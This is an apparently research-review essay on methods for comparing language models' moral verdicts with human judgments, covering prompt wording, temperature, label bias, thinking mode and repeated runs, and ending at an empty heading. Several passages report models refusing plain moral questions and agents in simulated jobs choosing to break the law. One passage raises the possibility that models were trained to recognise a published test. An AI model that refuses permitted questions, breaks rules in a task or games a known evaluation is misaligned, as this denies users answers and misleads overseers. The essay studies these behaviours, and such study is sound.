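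Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, examined how model and human verdicts compare as people disagree more. They started with 22,451 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as forum posts, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. One weakness of the design is that the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones.

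For each dilemma, the researchers collected as many verdicts from a model as they had from people. They then took the absolute difference between the share of human verdicts and the share of model verdicts that were "acceptable". With only two options, this is the total variation distance. If 60% of human verdicts and 90% of model verdicts are "acceptable", the distance is 0.30.

The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance for the GPT models rose to about 0.34. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not help. Mixing the answers of several models helped only a little.

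GPT-4o-mini's average distance over all dilemmas, 0.25, is hard to interpret without a baseline. The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size, from 50–60% agreement among commenters to 90–100%. If each group averages the middle of its range, a model that matched the majority in every run would be off by 0.45 in the most divided group and 0.05 in the most united one, for an average of 0.25. A model that returned "acceptable" in exactly half its runs on every dilemma would also average 0.25, but it would be off by 0.05 in the most divided group and 0.45 in the most united one.

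GPT-4o-mini's average is no better than that of a model with no moral opinions, and several others did worse. Unlike that model, however, they make their largest errors where people are divided, as one would expect from a respondent who mostly sides with the majority.

Temperature made a large difference:

| Model | Distance at temperature 0 | Distance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
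| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Several models mixed | 0.29 | 0.22 |

All ten models were closer to people at temperature 1, so Russo and colleagues used that temperature for their main results. Choosing the temperature this way is calibration, although they report both sets of figures. The improvement is also partly automatic. Near-unanimous answers at temperature 0 cannot reproduce a split among people, and a higher temperature brings a model closer to them on divided dilemmas even if it cannot distinguish those dilemmas from others. Better evidence that it can would be its answers splitting more evenly, at one fixed temperature, on the dilemmas where people split more evenly.

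The researchers brought the model much closer to human verdicts with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling, which reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.08. They worked out how often commenters appealed to each of 60 values, such as honesty or care, in discussions of a given topic. Before each answer, they gave the model a different sample of these values. But they estimated the frequencies from all the comments in the dataset, including those on the dilemmas they were testing. The result shows that information about human values can steer a model towards human verdicts, but measuring how well the method works on new dilemmas would require a held-out test.

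### Asking a model to predict people

Dillion and colleagues suggest that researchers should ask a model directly how people's ratings vary, because repeated questioning is a poor way to measure how well it can predict human disagreement. They used all 72 original scenarios and 72 rewritten ones. For the usual method, repeated questioning, they asked each model 500 times, at temperature 1, to rate how ethical the scenario was. For the direct methods, they told the model to imagine that a sample of people had rated the scenario. In one prompt, they asked what proportion would choose each number from −4 to 4. In others, they asked for the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, and used these to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also tried a hybrid method that averaged the two resulting distributions.

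The table gives the distances for the moral scenarios, averaged over the four models, and for the pooled answers from all 32 countries in the family survey.

| Method | Scenarios: total variation | Scenarios: earth mover's | Family survey, GPT-4.1: total variation | Family survey, Llama: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
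| Proportions | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The best method depends on both the model and the measure. Every direct method beat repeated questions on total variation. Asking for proportions cut GPT-5's distance on the scenarios from 0.54 to 0.27, but it worked badly for Qwen, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Qwen's poor estimates partly explain why asking for proportions did worse than repeated questions on the earth mover's measure.

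The comparison on the scenarios changes two things at once. The repeated question is about the model's own rating, while the direct questions are about other people. The narrow spread of the repeated answers might mean that the model has a fairly settled view, since people who know that a question divides the public don't change their own answer each time they are asked.

The family survey allows a fairer comparison because its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both methods asked about people. GPT-4.1's distance still fell from 0.52 to 0.13 when it gave proportions instead. This is good evidence that the model had information about human disagreement that repeated role-play failed to bring out. A model asked 500 times to answer as a random participant tends to give much the same answers each time. The two methods also used different temperatures,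 1 for repeated questions and 0 for direct ones, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, both because the gap is so large and because a lower temperature would normally make repeated answers vary even less.

A model can predict people's moral judgments well without sharing them. Similarly, a vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to eat meat can predict quite accurately how many people disagree with her. Scoring her predictions would measure how well she knows public opinion, not whether she shares it. In Himmelreich's 100 runs, GPT-4o never approved of pushing the person off the footbridge. If it were asked what share of people would approve, an answer of 17% would match the Many Labs 2 figure exactly, but its own verdict would be just as far from theirs as before.

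An accurate prediction therefore supports an output claim about predictions. It does not support the claim that the model's verdicts resemble people's, and it offers even less support for a process claim, because most people do not decide whether an act is wrong by estimating what percentage of the population would say so. Moral competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, requires the model to respond to what makes the act right or wrong, whereas forecasting opinion well only requires knowing what people think about it.

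Asking a language model for its own moral verdict is different from asking it to predict people's verdicts. The two questions have different right answers whenever people disagree, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. This would hold even if a model has no moral view of its own, as may be the case, and "How ethical is this?" only asks it to predict what a helpful assistant would say, an answer settled by the developers' training. One of the prompts that Dillion and colleagues used asks for the model's own rating and then its estimate of the human average. Comparing these two answers for each scenario would measure how far a model's verdicts depart from what it expects people to say.

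Prediction may be enough for someone who wants to replace participants. A researcher planning a survey, for example, could use a model to find out which questions are likely to divide people. But the family survey also shows that a model can describe a population fairly well and still predict its members' answers poorly. When Llama was given the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 real participants, the correlation between its predictions of their individual answers and their actual answers was only 0.28.

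Researchers also can't rely on the model's reported confidence to identify its errors. GPT-5 reported less confidence in its ratings on the moral scenarios where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44), but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its ratings were from the human average (−0.02).

The family survey data appeared in August 2025, after both models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. But this was the fifth round of the module, and the training text may well have included results from earlier rounds. Opinions about family life change slowly enough that those results would be a good guide to the new ones.

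### How much each factor counts

Another way to go beyond a single percentage is to estimate how much each feature of a case affects the verdict. The best-known data of this kind come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The accidents varied randomly in nine ways, including the number and age of the potential victims, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were obeying the law.

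Because the other features vary at random, they balance out over many accidents, and the researcher can isolate the effect of one feature by comparing how often respondents spare each side. If they spare the humans in 80% of the accidents that set humans against pets, and the pets in 20%, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This difference is called the *average marginal component effect*. It is 0 if the feature makes no difference, 1 if respondents always spare one side, and −1 if they always spare the other.

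bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, estimated these effects for 52 models, most of which judged 10,000 or 50,000 accidents. They then measured each model's distance from people. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to nine dimensions: they squared the difference between the model and people on each of the nine features, added up the squares and took the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every feature would be at a distance of 0.9.

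Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Llama models with 70 billion parameters were at distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and most of the smaller ones were at 1.1 to 1.6. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size, 8 billion parameters, were at 0.8 and 1.6. Newer versions were often no closer than older ones, and Google's smallest Gemma model moved from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. The closest model overall was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, at 0.6.

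As a baseline, a model that chose at random would have an effect of 0 for every feature. Its distance from people would be roughly 1.1 or 1.2, based on the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote (about 0.6 for humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the old and 0.1 for women over men). The median distance for the open models was 1.2, so about half of them were no closer to people than a model choosing at random. The correlation with size may therefore largely reflect whether a model could do the task at all.

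Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend, with larger and more capable models further from the human average for almost every developer. He compared models' judgments of 116 descriptions of minor and serious wrongs, such as a student copying another's exam answers, with earlier ratings by a representative sample of Americans. The models mostly judged harm and unfairness more severely than the Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely.

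The two results can both be true. Very small models may give nearly random answers, in which case any improvement brings them closer to people. Once a model can do the task reliably, further training may make its answers firmer and different from the average person's. GPT-4o was slightly further from people than GPT-4 in the Moral Machine comparison, at 0.9 to 1.0. But the two studies used different questions, human samples and measures of distance. Kirgis also describes his results as preliminary because they rest on one survey and a small number of answers from each model.

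Bin Ahmad and Takemoto's other main result is that models overemphasise some principles. Like people, GPT-4 favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but its effects were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means that GPT-4 spared the humans at least 95% of the time, while people did so about 80% of the time. A comparison of majority verdicts would have counted this as perfect agreement. The researchers describe such preferences as excessively rigid and worry about their consequences in a real car.

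A less worrying explanation for part of the gap is that the human effect of 0.6 pools many people's answers. Suppose that 80% of people would always save the humans and 20% would always save the pets. The pooled effect would be 0.6, but each individual's effect would be 1 or −1. A model at 0.9 would then be less rigid than anyone in the sample, and would look rigid only because the researchers compared a single respondent with a pooled sample. Testing this would require calculating effects for individuals who had each judged many accidents. A higher temperature would usually also have lowered GPT-4's effects towards the human figure.

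This explanation does not cover cases where a model's preference is the opposite of people's, because pooling cannot reverse a preference. Several Claude models favoured the car's passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of about −0.4, while people slightly favoured the pedestrians.

### From verdicts to "reasoning"

All these studies measure verdicts, but some describe their results in terms of reasoning. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios from earlier research on 1,675 Iranian bilinguals. They wanted to know whether the models favoured utilitarian answers, as many people expect of a machine. They concluded that the models did not, and that the models' judgments were sensitive to context in a way that reflects complex moral trade-offs.

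The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable but limited. Both models refused to push the person off the footbridge, though 37% of participants answering in Persian and 50% of those answering in Arabic were willing to. Both also refused to keep the money from a lost wallet, lie on a résumé, or have lunch with a judge to win a case. In other scenarios they accepted some harm to save more lives. The models clearly did not give the utilitarian answer every time.

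But the data show very little about how stable these verdicts are. For the last four questions, the results list a single answer from each model, which the table shows as "100%" next to percentages based on hundreds of people. A model that would refuse in 70% of runs has a 70% chance of producing the same entry as one that would always refuse. The researchers used the public chat websites and did not control the temperature, which they acknowledge as a limitation. ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 made the same choice 82.4% of the time, and two versions of Sonnet did so 70.6% of the time.

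A single answer also cannot match a divided public. In one version of the trolley problem, 27% of participants chose to push the person, 34% to flip the switch and 39% to do nothing. Both models chose to flip the switch. Barabadi and colleagues see an overall similarity here, but a model would have agreed with between 27% and 39% of participants whichever option it picked.

The study's labels are also a problem, because it labels keeping the money from the wallet utilitarian and giving it up deontological. The person in the story would be spending a stranger's money on their own expenses, and a utilitarian, who has to count the stranger's loss as well, could easily refuse. Someone who has never thought about either theory could also refuse, just because they know that people disapprove of theft.

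At least three processes would produce most of the pattern. A model might weigh duties against consequences in each case. It might repeat the answer that people most often give to similar questions in its training text. Or its training as an assistant might have taught it to avoid endorsing violence and dishonesty. Barabadi and colleagues give this third explanation for the models' low ratings of every option in a scenario about handing an employee over to smugglers. Any of the three would lead a model to refuse to push the person, steal the money or lie on the résumé, so by the calculation in the previous section, these verdicts hardly change the odds between them.

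Barabadi and colleagues write that a deontological answer is not evidence of a conscious decision-maker, and that the outputs stem from the training data. But they also suggest that one can attribute to AI systems some of the motivational and cognitive mechanisms found in human beings, because the models, like people, usually rated doing nothing as immoral. The ratings do not support this claim about how the models reach their verdicts. In the smuggler scenario, ChatGPT gave the lowest possible rating both to doing nothing and to shooting the employee. A general reluctance to call anything in such a story moral would explain both ratings.

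The most useful evidence comes from a scenario with several versions, in which a hospital director must decide whether to take his own son off a ventilator for the sake of five other patients. Both models approved when this would save the five patients' lives and disapproved when their lives did not depend on it. The verdict changed along with a morally relevant fact, and a blanket rule against harming the son would not have produced that change. With so few answers, the change could still be due to chance. The models could also have learned it from similar stories.

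## Experiments that vary the prompt, the sampling and the date

If a model's verdict depends on the moral features of a case, it should stay the same when a researcher changes only the way of asking. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt that it does. The researchers questioned ChatGPT on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release. They asked in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Both the wording and the random sampling differed between conversations, so either could have caused the contradiction. Later experiments keep the case fixed and try to separate the effects of wording, sampling and date.

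### A claimed utilitarian turn

Two of those three researchers later examined whether ChatGPT's advice had changed as its models improved. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, which OpenAI built to reason before answering. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per dilemma. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and contained the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no and state how many people would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form. In the table, "other" means that the model discussed the dilemma without choosing, and "refused" means that it declined to answer.

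| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues called the difference a utilitarian turn. The difference fitted a well-known theory that deliberation leads people to favour utilitarian answers. But they had used one prompt per dilemma and acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to check whether the answers were consistent.

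Their prompt has at least three features that could affect the answer regardless of how the model assesses the moral case. It puts "Yes" before "No", it asks for advice, and it names the dilemma without describing it. Himmelreich changed each feature in turn and ran the resulting four prompts 100 times each on four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly, while o3 and o3-mini reason first. OpenAI had already retired o1-mini. He ran the tests in March 2026 on versions dating from July 2024 to April 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

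| Share of "Yes" | Original prompt | "No" listed first | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trolley | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3, trolley | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
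| o3, footbridge | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley case, the reasoning models had looked more utilitarian than GPT-4o mainly because they gave a clear answer more often. GPT-4o's low rate of yes answers came mostly from refusals and unclear answers, and it nearly always said yes to two of the reworded prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, said yes to the original prompt every time.

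Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, but his results suggest that the prompt must also name the dilemma to produce them. GPT-4o said yes in all 100 runs of the prompt that asks for advice but describes the case instead of naming it. It also almost always answered the prompt that names the dilemma but asks about permissibility. Other combinations might matter as well, because three features with two options each make eight possible prompts, and Himmelreich ran four.

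The footbridge result partly holds. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini approved of pushing in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while the two models that answer directly never approved. The original prompt hid most of this difference because o3-mini refused to answer it in 86% of runs and o3 in 55%, and when they did answer, both mostly said no. GPT-4o-mini had the highest approval rate for any footbridge prompt, 92%, when asked whether pushing was permissible. o3's rate on that prompt was 9%, so someone who compared the two models on it alone could have concluded that reasoning makes models less utilitarian.

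Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o's approval of diverting the trolley is either 57 percentage points lower or 29 points higher than that of the people in Many Labs 2. On the footbridge question, o3-mini's approval is either 15 points lower or 54 points higher than theirs.

### Refusals and the date

Even with a single prompt, the result depends on how the researcher counts refusals and unclear answers. Pfeffer and colleagues' data yield three approval rates for o1-mini on the footbridge case. It answered yes in 40% of all requests, 60% of those it did not refuse, and 67% of those where it gave a clear yes or no. GPT-4o's approval rate on Himmelreich's original trolley prompt is 14% of all requests but 45% of clear answers. If the model had given a verdict every time, its approval rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 83%. The human approval rate of 71% in Many Labs 2 is within that range,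 so this prompt cannot show whether GPT-4o approves more or less often than people do.

Himmelreich discovered by accident that the date matters too. GPT-4o's yes rate on the original trolley prompt fell from 30% in 1,000 requests to 14% in 100 requests nine days later. If the true rate had stayed the same and the draws were independent, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier found a rate of 41.5% with the same version of GPT-4o. Over the three measurements, outright refusals rose from 1.7% to 13.7% to 21%. Some of the first rise may reflect differences in how responses were classified, since Himmelreich could only try to match the earlier method.

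OpenAI's interface returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration behind each answer. Himmelreich did not save this code, so he could not check whether the configuration had changed. The drift may also be limited to prompts that the model is inclined to refuse. He has results from only one date for the two prompts that produced 99% and 100%, so nobody knows whether those figures would also have changed.

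### Labels and positions

Many comparisons ask the model to choose between two labelled options, which allows it to favour a label or a position. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Takemoto, who gave models accident scenarios like those in the Moral Machine. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto concluded that most models shared important human priorities, such as saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but applied them more rigidly than people do.

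Oh and Demberg first reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, almost exactly. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks the second option is ignoring the victims, so in a balanced experiment all its measured preferences should be zero. They were not zero here because Takemoto's program distributed the victims unevenly. In the accidents that set humans against pets, choosing the second option spared the humans in 6,278 cases and the pets in 2,039. A respondent who always chose it would therefore spare the humans 75% of the time and the pets 25%, an effect of about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for human respondents. The same respondent would also seem to favour the young over the old by about 0.5, which matches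 the human effect. A respondent that never considered the victims could thus look quite human on these two features. On others it would not, since it would also seem to prefer saving the smaller group.

Oh and Demberg balanced the accidents and tested more models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed clearer preferences, but on many features these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg then gave four open models the same accidents in 16 prompt formats. Some formats swapped the labels or the order of the outcomes, and others changed only the separators between parts of the prompt or turned an instruction into a question.

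| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg also checked whether the models understood the task by using accidents in which one option killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose that option 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. They conclude that the model could follow the instructions but could not reason about a dilemma. They reject Takemoto's findings about what models prefer and broader claims that models reason about morality as well as humans.

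Oh and Demberg make a strong case against the 2024 figures, because the design could produce preferences that the models did not have. But the conclusion that models cannot reason about dilemmas goes too far for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. In one test, Oh and Demberg used accidents in which the victims differed in a single feature, and compared the answers to three prompts at a time. Three random guesses would disagree 75% of the time. Llama's answers disagreed 70% of the time when the victims differed in gender, but only 22% when they differed in number and 16% when the choice was between humans and pets. The model was close to guessing about gender, on which people also have only a weak preference, but far more consistent on the two priorities that Takemoto had emphasised. The criticism of the design applies to the later comparison of 52 models by bin Ahmad and Takemoto only if the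 accidents in that study had the same imbalance.

### Temperature and repeated runs

An appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* isolates the effect of temperature. The researchers placed seven models in a simulated job where they could break the law, and counted how often each one did. They ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, refused to break the law at every temperature. Mistral Small broke it in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. DeepSeek V3.1 changed most, rising from 5% at a temperature of 0 to 53% at 0.6 and then declining. Qwen3 rose from 2% to about 30%. If DeepSeek's verdict were a single token, its share could not rise and then fall in this way, so the model presumably writes other text before it acts, and the temperature affects that text too.

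Repeated runs at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 points, but ordinary sampling error could account for much of that. If the true rate were 50%, the highest and lowest of six batches of 300 independent runs would typically differ by about 7 points.

Lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation. At a temperature of 0, identical requests should always produce the same answer, but DeepSeek broke the law in about 16 of its 300 runs. One possible reason is that servers process many users' requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Researchers who set the temperature to 0 and ask only once may therefore record an answer that the model rarely gives.

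The appendix has no human data, so these figures do not measure how similar models are to people. But the 48-point range is more than twice the gap between the two human samples on the trolley question (89% and 71%). A setting with an effect that large could easily determine whether a model appears to match people.

### Thinking on and off

Pfeffer and colleagues compared two models, so their result could reflect any difference in how OpenAI trained them. Switching thinking mode on and off in one model is a better test of what reasoning does. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, published in May 2026, does this with five models and 100 moral scenarios. It takes three answers per scenario in each mode and compares the majority verdicts.

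| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% |

Thinking changed few verdicts, but the amount of thinking varied widely between models. Claude used only 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, so its result is little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini used 16 times as many and changed its verdicts just as rarely, although its "instant" setting also allows a little thinking. Thinking also didn't consistently move the five models towards describing their own answers as utilitarian.

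The study did not survey people, but its results limit how much thinking could affect a model's agreement with them. Each changed verdict can raise or lower agreement with the human majority by one scenario, so switching thinking on could change the agreement rate on these 100 scenarios by at most 9 percentage points. This limit applies only to majority verdicts, since the probabilities behind them could shift much further without crossing 50%.

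Thinking may matter more when a case is contested. On the 21 scenarios where the five models disagreed in instant mode, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. With thinking on, the average rose to 6.7. On the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, a model dissented in four with thinking on. The study treats the increase in agreement as tentative, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons made. The scenarios were also grouped by whether the models agreed in instant mode, and some of that disagreement was probably chance. A second run in instant mode might therefore also have shown more agreement on the 21 scenarios and less on the 79. Running instant mode twice would show how much of the change is due to thinking.

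### Are people any steadier?

People's moral judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people similar cases in different orders, including versions of the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's, and it influenced which moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted when the researchers encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering. Unstable verdicts therefore don't prove that a respondent has no capacity for moral judgment, unless many philosophers lack it too.

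An order effect between cases is different from a preference for the option labeled B. Someone who has just condemned pushing a person off the footbridge may judge the trolley case more harshly in order to be consistent. A model that answers each question in a new session has no earlier answer to be consistent with. For a fair comparison, people and models need to see the same changes in wording.

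*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the moral judgments of language models and people. Dolan (2025) describes its four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. People are known to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

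The second experiment, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. If a respondent tends to say no, swapping "Should I act?" for "Should I refrain?" reverses the advice. The models showed this tendency, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. An earlier version of the article, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, excludes GPT-4o from this finding. In the third experiment, which used everyday conflicts from Reddit, the models showed the same two biases.

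How closely the models matched people also depended on which option required action. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also helped about half the time when helping required action, but they differed from people when it required none.

These results weaken the defence that people are just as unstable as models, at least models from 2024. They do not show that each individual is steadier than a model. Some participants might lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", which would cancel out in the average. A model's repeated answers all come from the same weights, so nothing offsets a bias in the model. Researchers could compare individuals with models by asking the same people both versions, some weeks apart.

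In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The lean towards "no" therefore seems to come from training the model as an assistant, and it may reveal little about how the model weighs a dilemma.

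Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, also separates the model's response to the question from its response to the case, using a simple formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability of choosing an act, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One can read θ as how strongly the case favours the act for this model, and m as how strongly the form of the question pushes the answer. The sign before m depends on the form. The last term, s, sets how decisively the model turns its leaning into a choice, and Huang finds that it measurably differs from the temperature.

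Suppose that θ is 1, m is 2 and s is 1. The model chooses the act 95% of the time with one form of the question and 27% with the other. The log odds are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the model would choose the act 73% of the time if the form of the question had no effect. A researcher who used only one form could not tell how much of the result came from θ and how much from m. For GPT-4o-mini on the trolley question, m must be larger than θ, since the model usually answered "Yes" even when that meant leaving the lever alone. The formula assumes that the two forms shift the log odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, and it does not account for refusals.

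### Are newer models steadier?

Some evidence suggests that newer models are more consistent. In Oh and Demberg's tests, the share of accident scenarios on which a model gave the same answer in all 16 formats rose from 0% for Llama 2 7B to 12.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. The second model is also ten times as large, so the improvement can't be attributed to its being newer rather than larger. On Himmelreich's trolley prompts, o3 and o3-mini never fell below 86%, while GPT-4o ranged from 14% to 100%.

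The thinking-mode study also gave its five models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording. Every model gave the same verdict to both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether thinking was on or off. The author had expected more reversals and concluded that the models were much steadier than earlier research suggested. But ten pairs is a small test, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency rate of about 70%.

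The main experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, published in September 2026, points the other way. It tested nine recent models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the model had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation, keeping the morally relevant facts and all the numbers the same, and ran each version 100 times. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest change was 99 points, far more than sampling error could explain. These figures are each model's largest shift, so they overstate the effect of a typical paraphrase.

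Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies. In the first, it gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs with thinking off and on nine of the ten with thinking on, yet in the second it was the model whose behaviour changed by 99 points. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The first asked for moral opinions, often about cases that philosophers have discussed for decades, while the second required the model to act in an unfamiliar situation. The first also compared only majority verdicts, so it would usually not have detected a fall from 95% to 60% in how often the model gave a particular verdict.

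Huang's formula suggests another explanation. The wording has little effect on the verdict when θ is large but can decide it when θ is close to zero. The researchers wrote the workplace dilemmas so that a reasonable agent could choose either option. A model may therefore give steady verdicts on clear cases but not on close ones. Researchers would have to give several generations of models the same close cases to find out whether newer models are steadier.

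Answers that never change can be hard to interpret too. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS also refused to break the law in all 27,000 runs of a further test that varied the names, formatting and wording of the temperature task. They may have a firm disposition against breaking the law. But other researchers had published the task in 2024, so developers may instead have trained the models to recognise it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* acknowledges that its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

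### A procedure for comparing models with people

The following steps would make a comparison much harder to misread.

1. Preregister the model versions and all the settings, and say in advance how close a result must be to count as a match.

2. Combine the settings with each other. Naming or describing the case, asking for advice or about permissibility, and listing "Yes" or "No" first make eight prompts. Reversing what "Yes" means makes 16. At 100 runs each, which keeps the sampling error within about 10 points, that is 1,600 runs per dilemma. The thinking-mode study paid about $30 for 3,000 runs, so this would cost around $16 at the same rate, and more for models that reason at length. People should answer the same versions, with different participants assigned to each.

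3. Report the result for every combination, along with the full range. GPT-4o's average on Himmelreich's four trolley prompts is 57%, which is closer to the 71% from Many Labs 2 than any of the individual results. Publishing only the average would make the model look more like people than it did on any prompt.

4. Count refusals and unclear answers separately, then calculate the likeness both with and without them. When a model refused to answer, Barabadi and colleagues sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This produces a verdict for every question, but the first response should stay in the results, because an answer given under pressure may differ from one given freely. If people had no option to decline, the researcher should say so.

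5. Repeat the experiment on several dates, and run all the combinations on each date. If one prompt runs on Monday and another the following week, a change in the company's servers can look like an effect of the wording.

6. Record the exact version of the model, the time of each request, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the system fingerprint if the provider supplies one. Keep the full text of every answer so that others can apply a different coding rule. With an open model, researchers can also save the weights and run them on their own computers, where no provider can change the system between one test and the next.

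## Experiments that change the moral case

A model that gives the same verdict under every prompt may still be repeating an answer from its training text. Researchers can test for this by changing the case itself. Most people would disapprove if a man told his wife he was working late when he was out gambling. They would disapprove much less if he were arranging her surprise party, and they would not care whether he lied on a Monday or a Tuesday. A respondent guided by moral reasons should change its answer when a relevant fact changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. A respondent that has only learned to condemn lying to a spouse will agree with most people about the gambler but judge the party planner more harshly than they do.

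The test needs both morally relevant and irrelevant changes, because a model could pass the irrelevant ones by never changing its answer and the relevant ones by always changing it.

Researchers also have to decide which facts are relevant. For the output and process claims, they can use people's answers to decide, because the question is whether the model responds to the same changes as people do. Those answers aren't enough for judging moral competence, because people may also be swayed by things that ought not to matter. A model that ignored those things would be more competent, even though it would be less like people.

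### Adversarial cases

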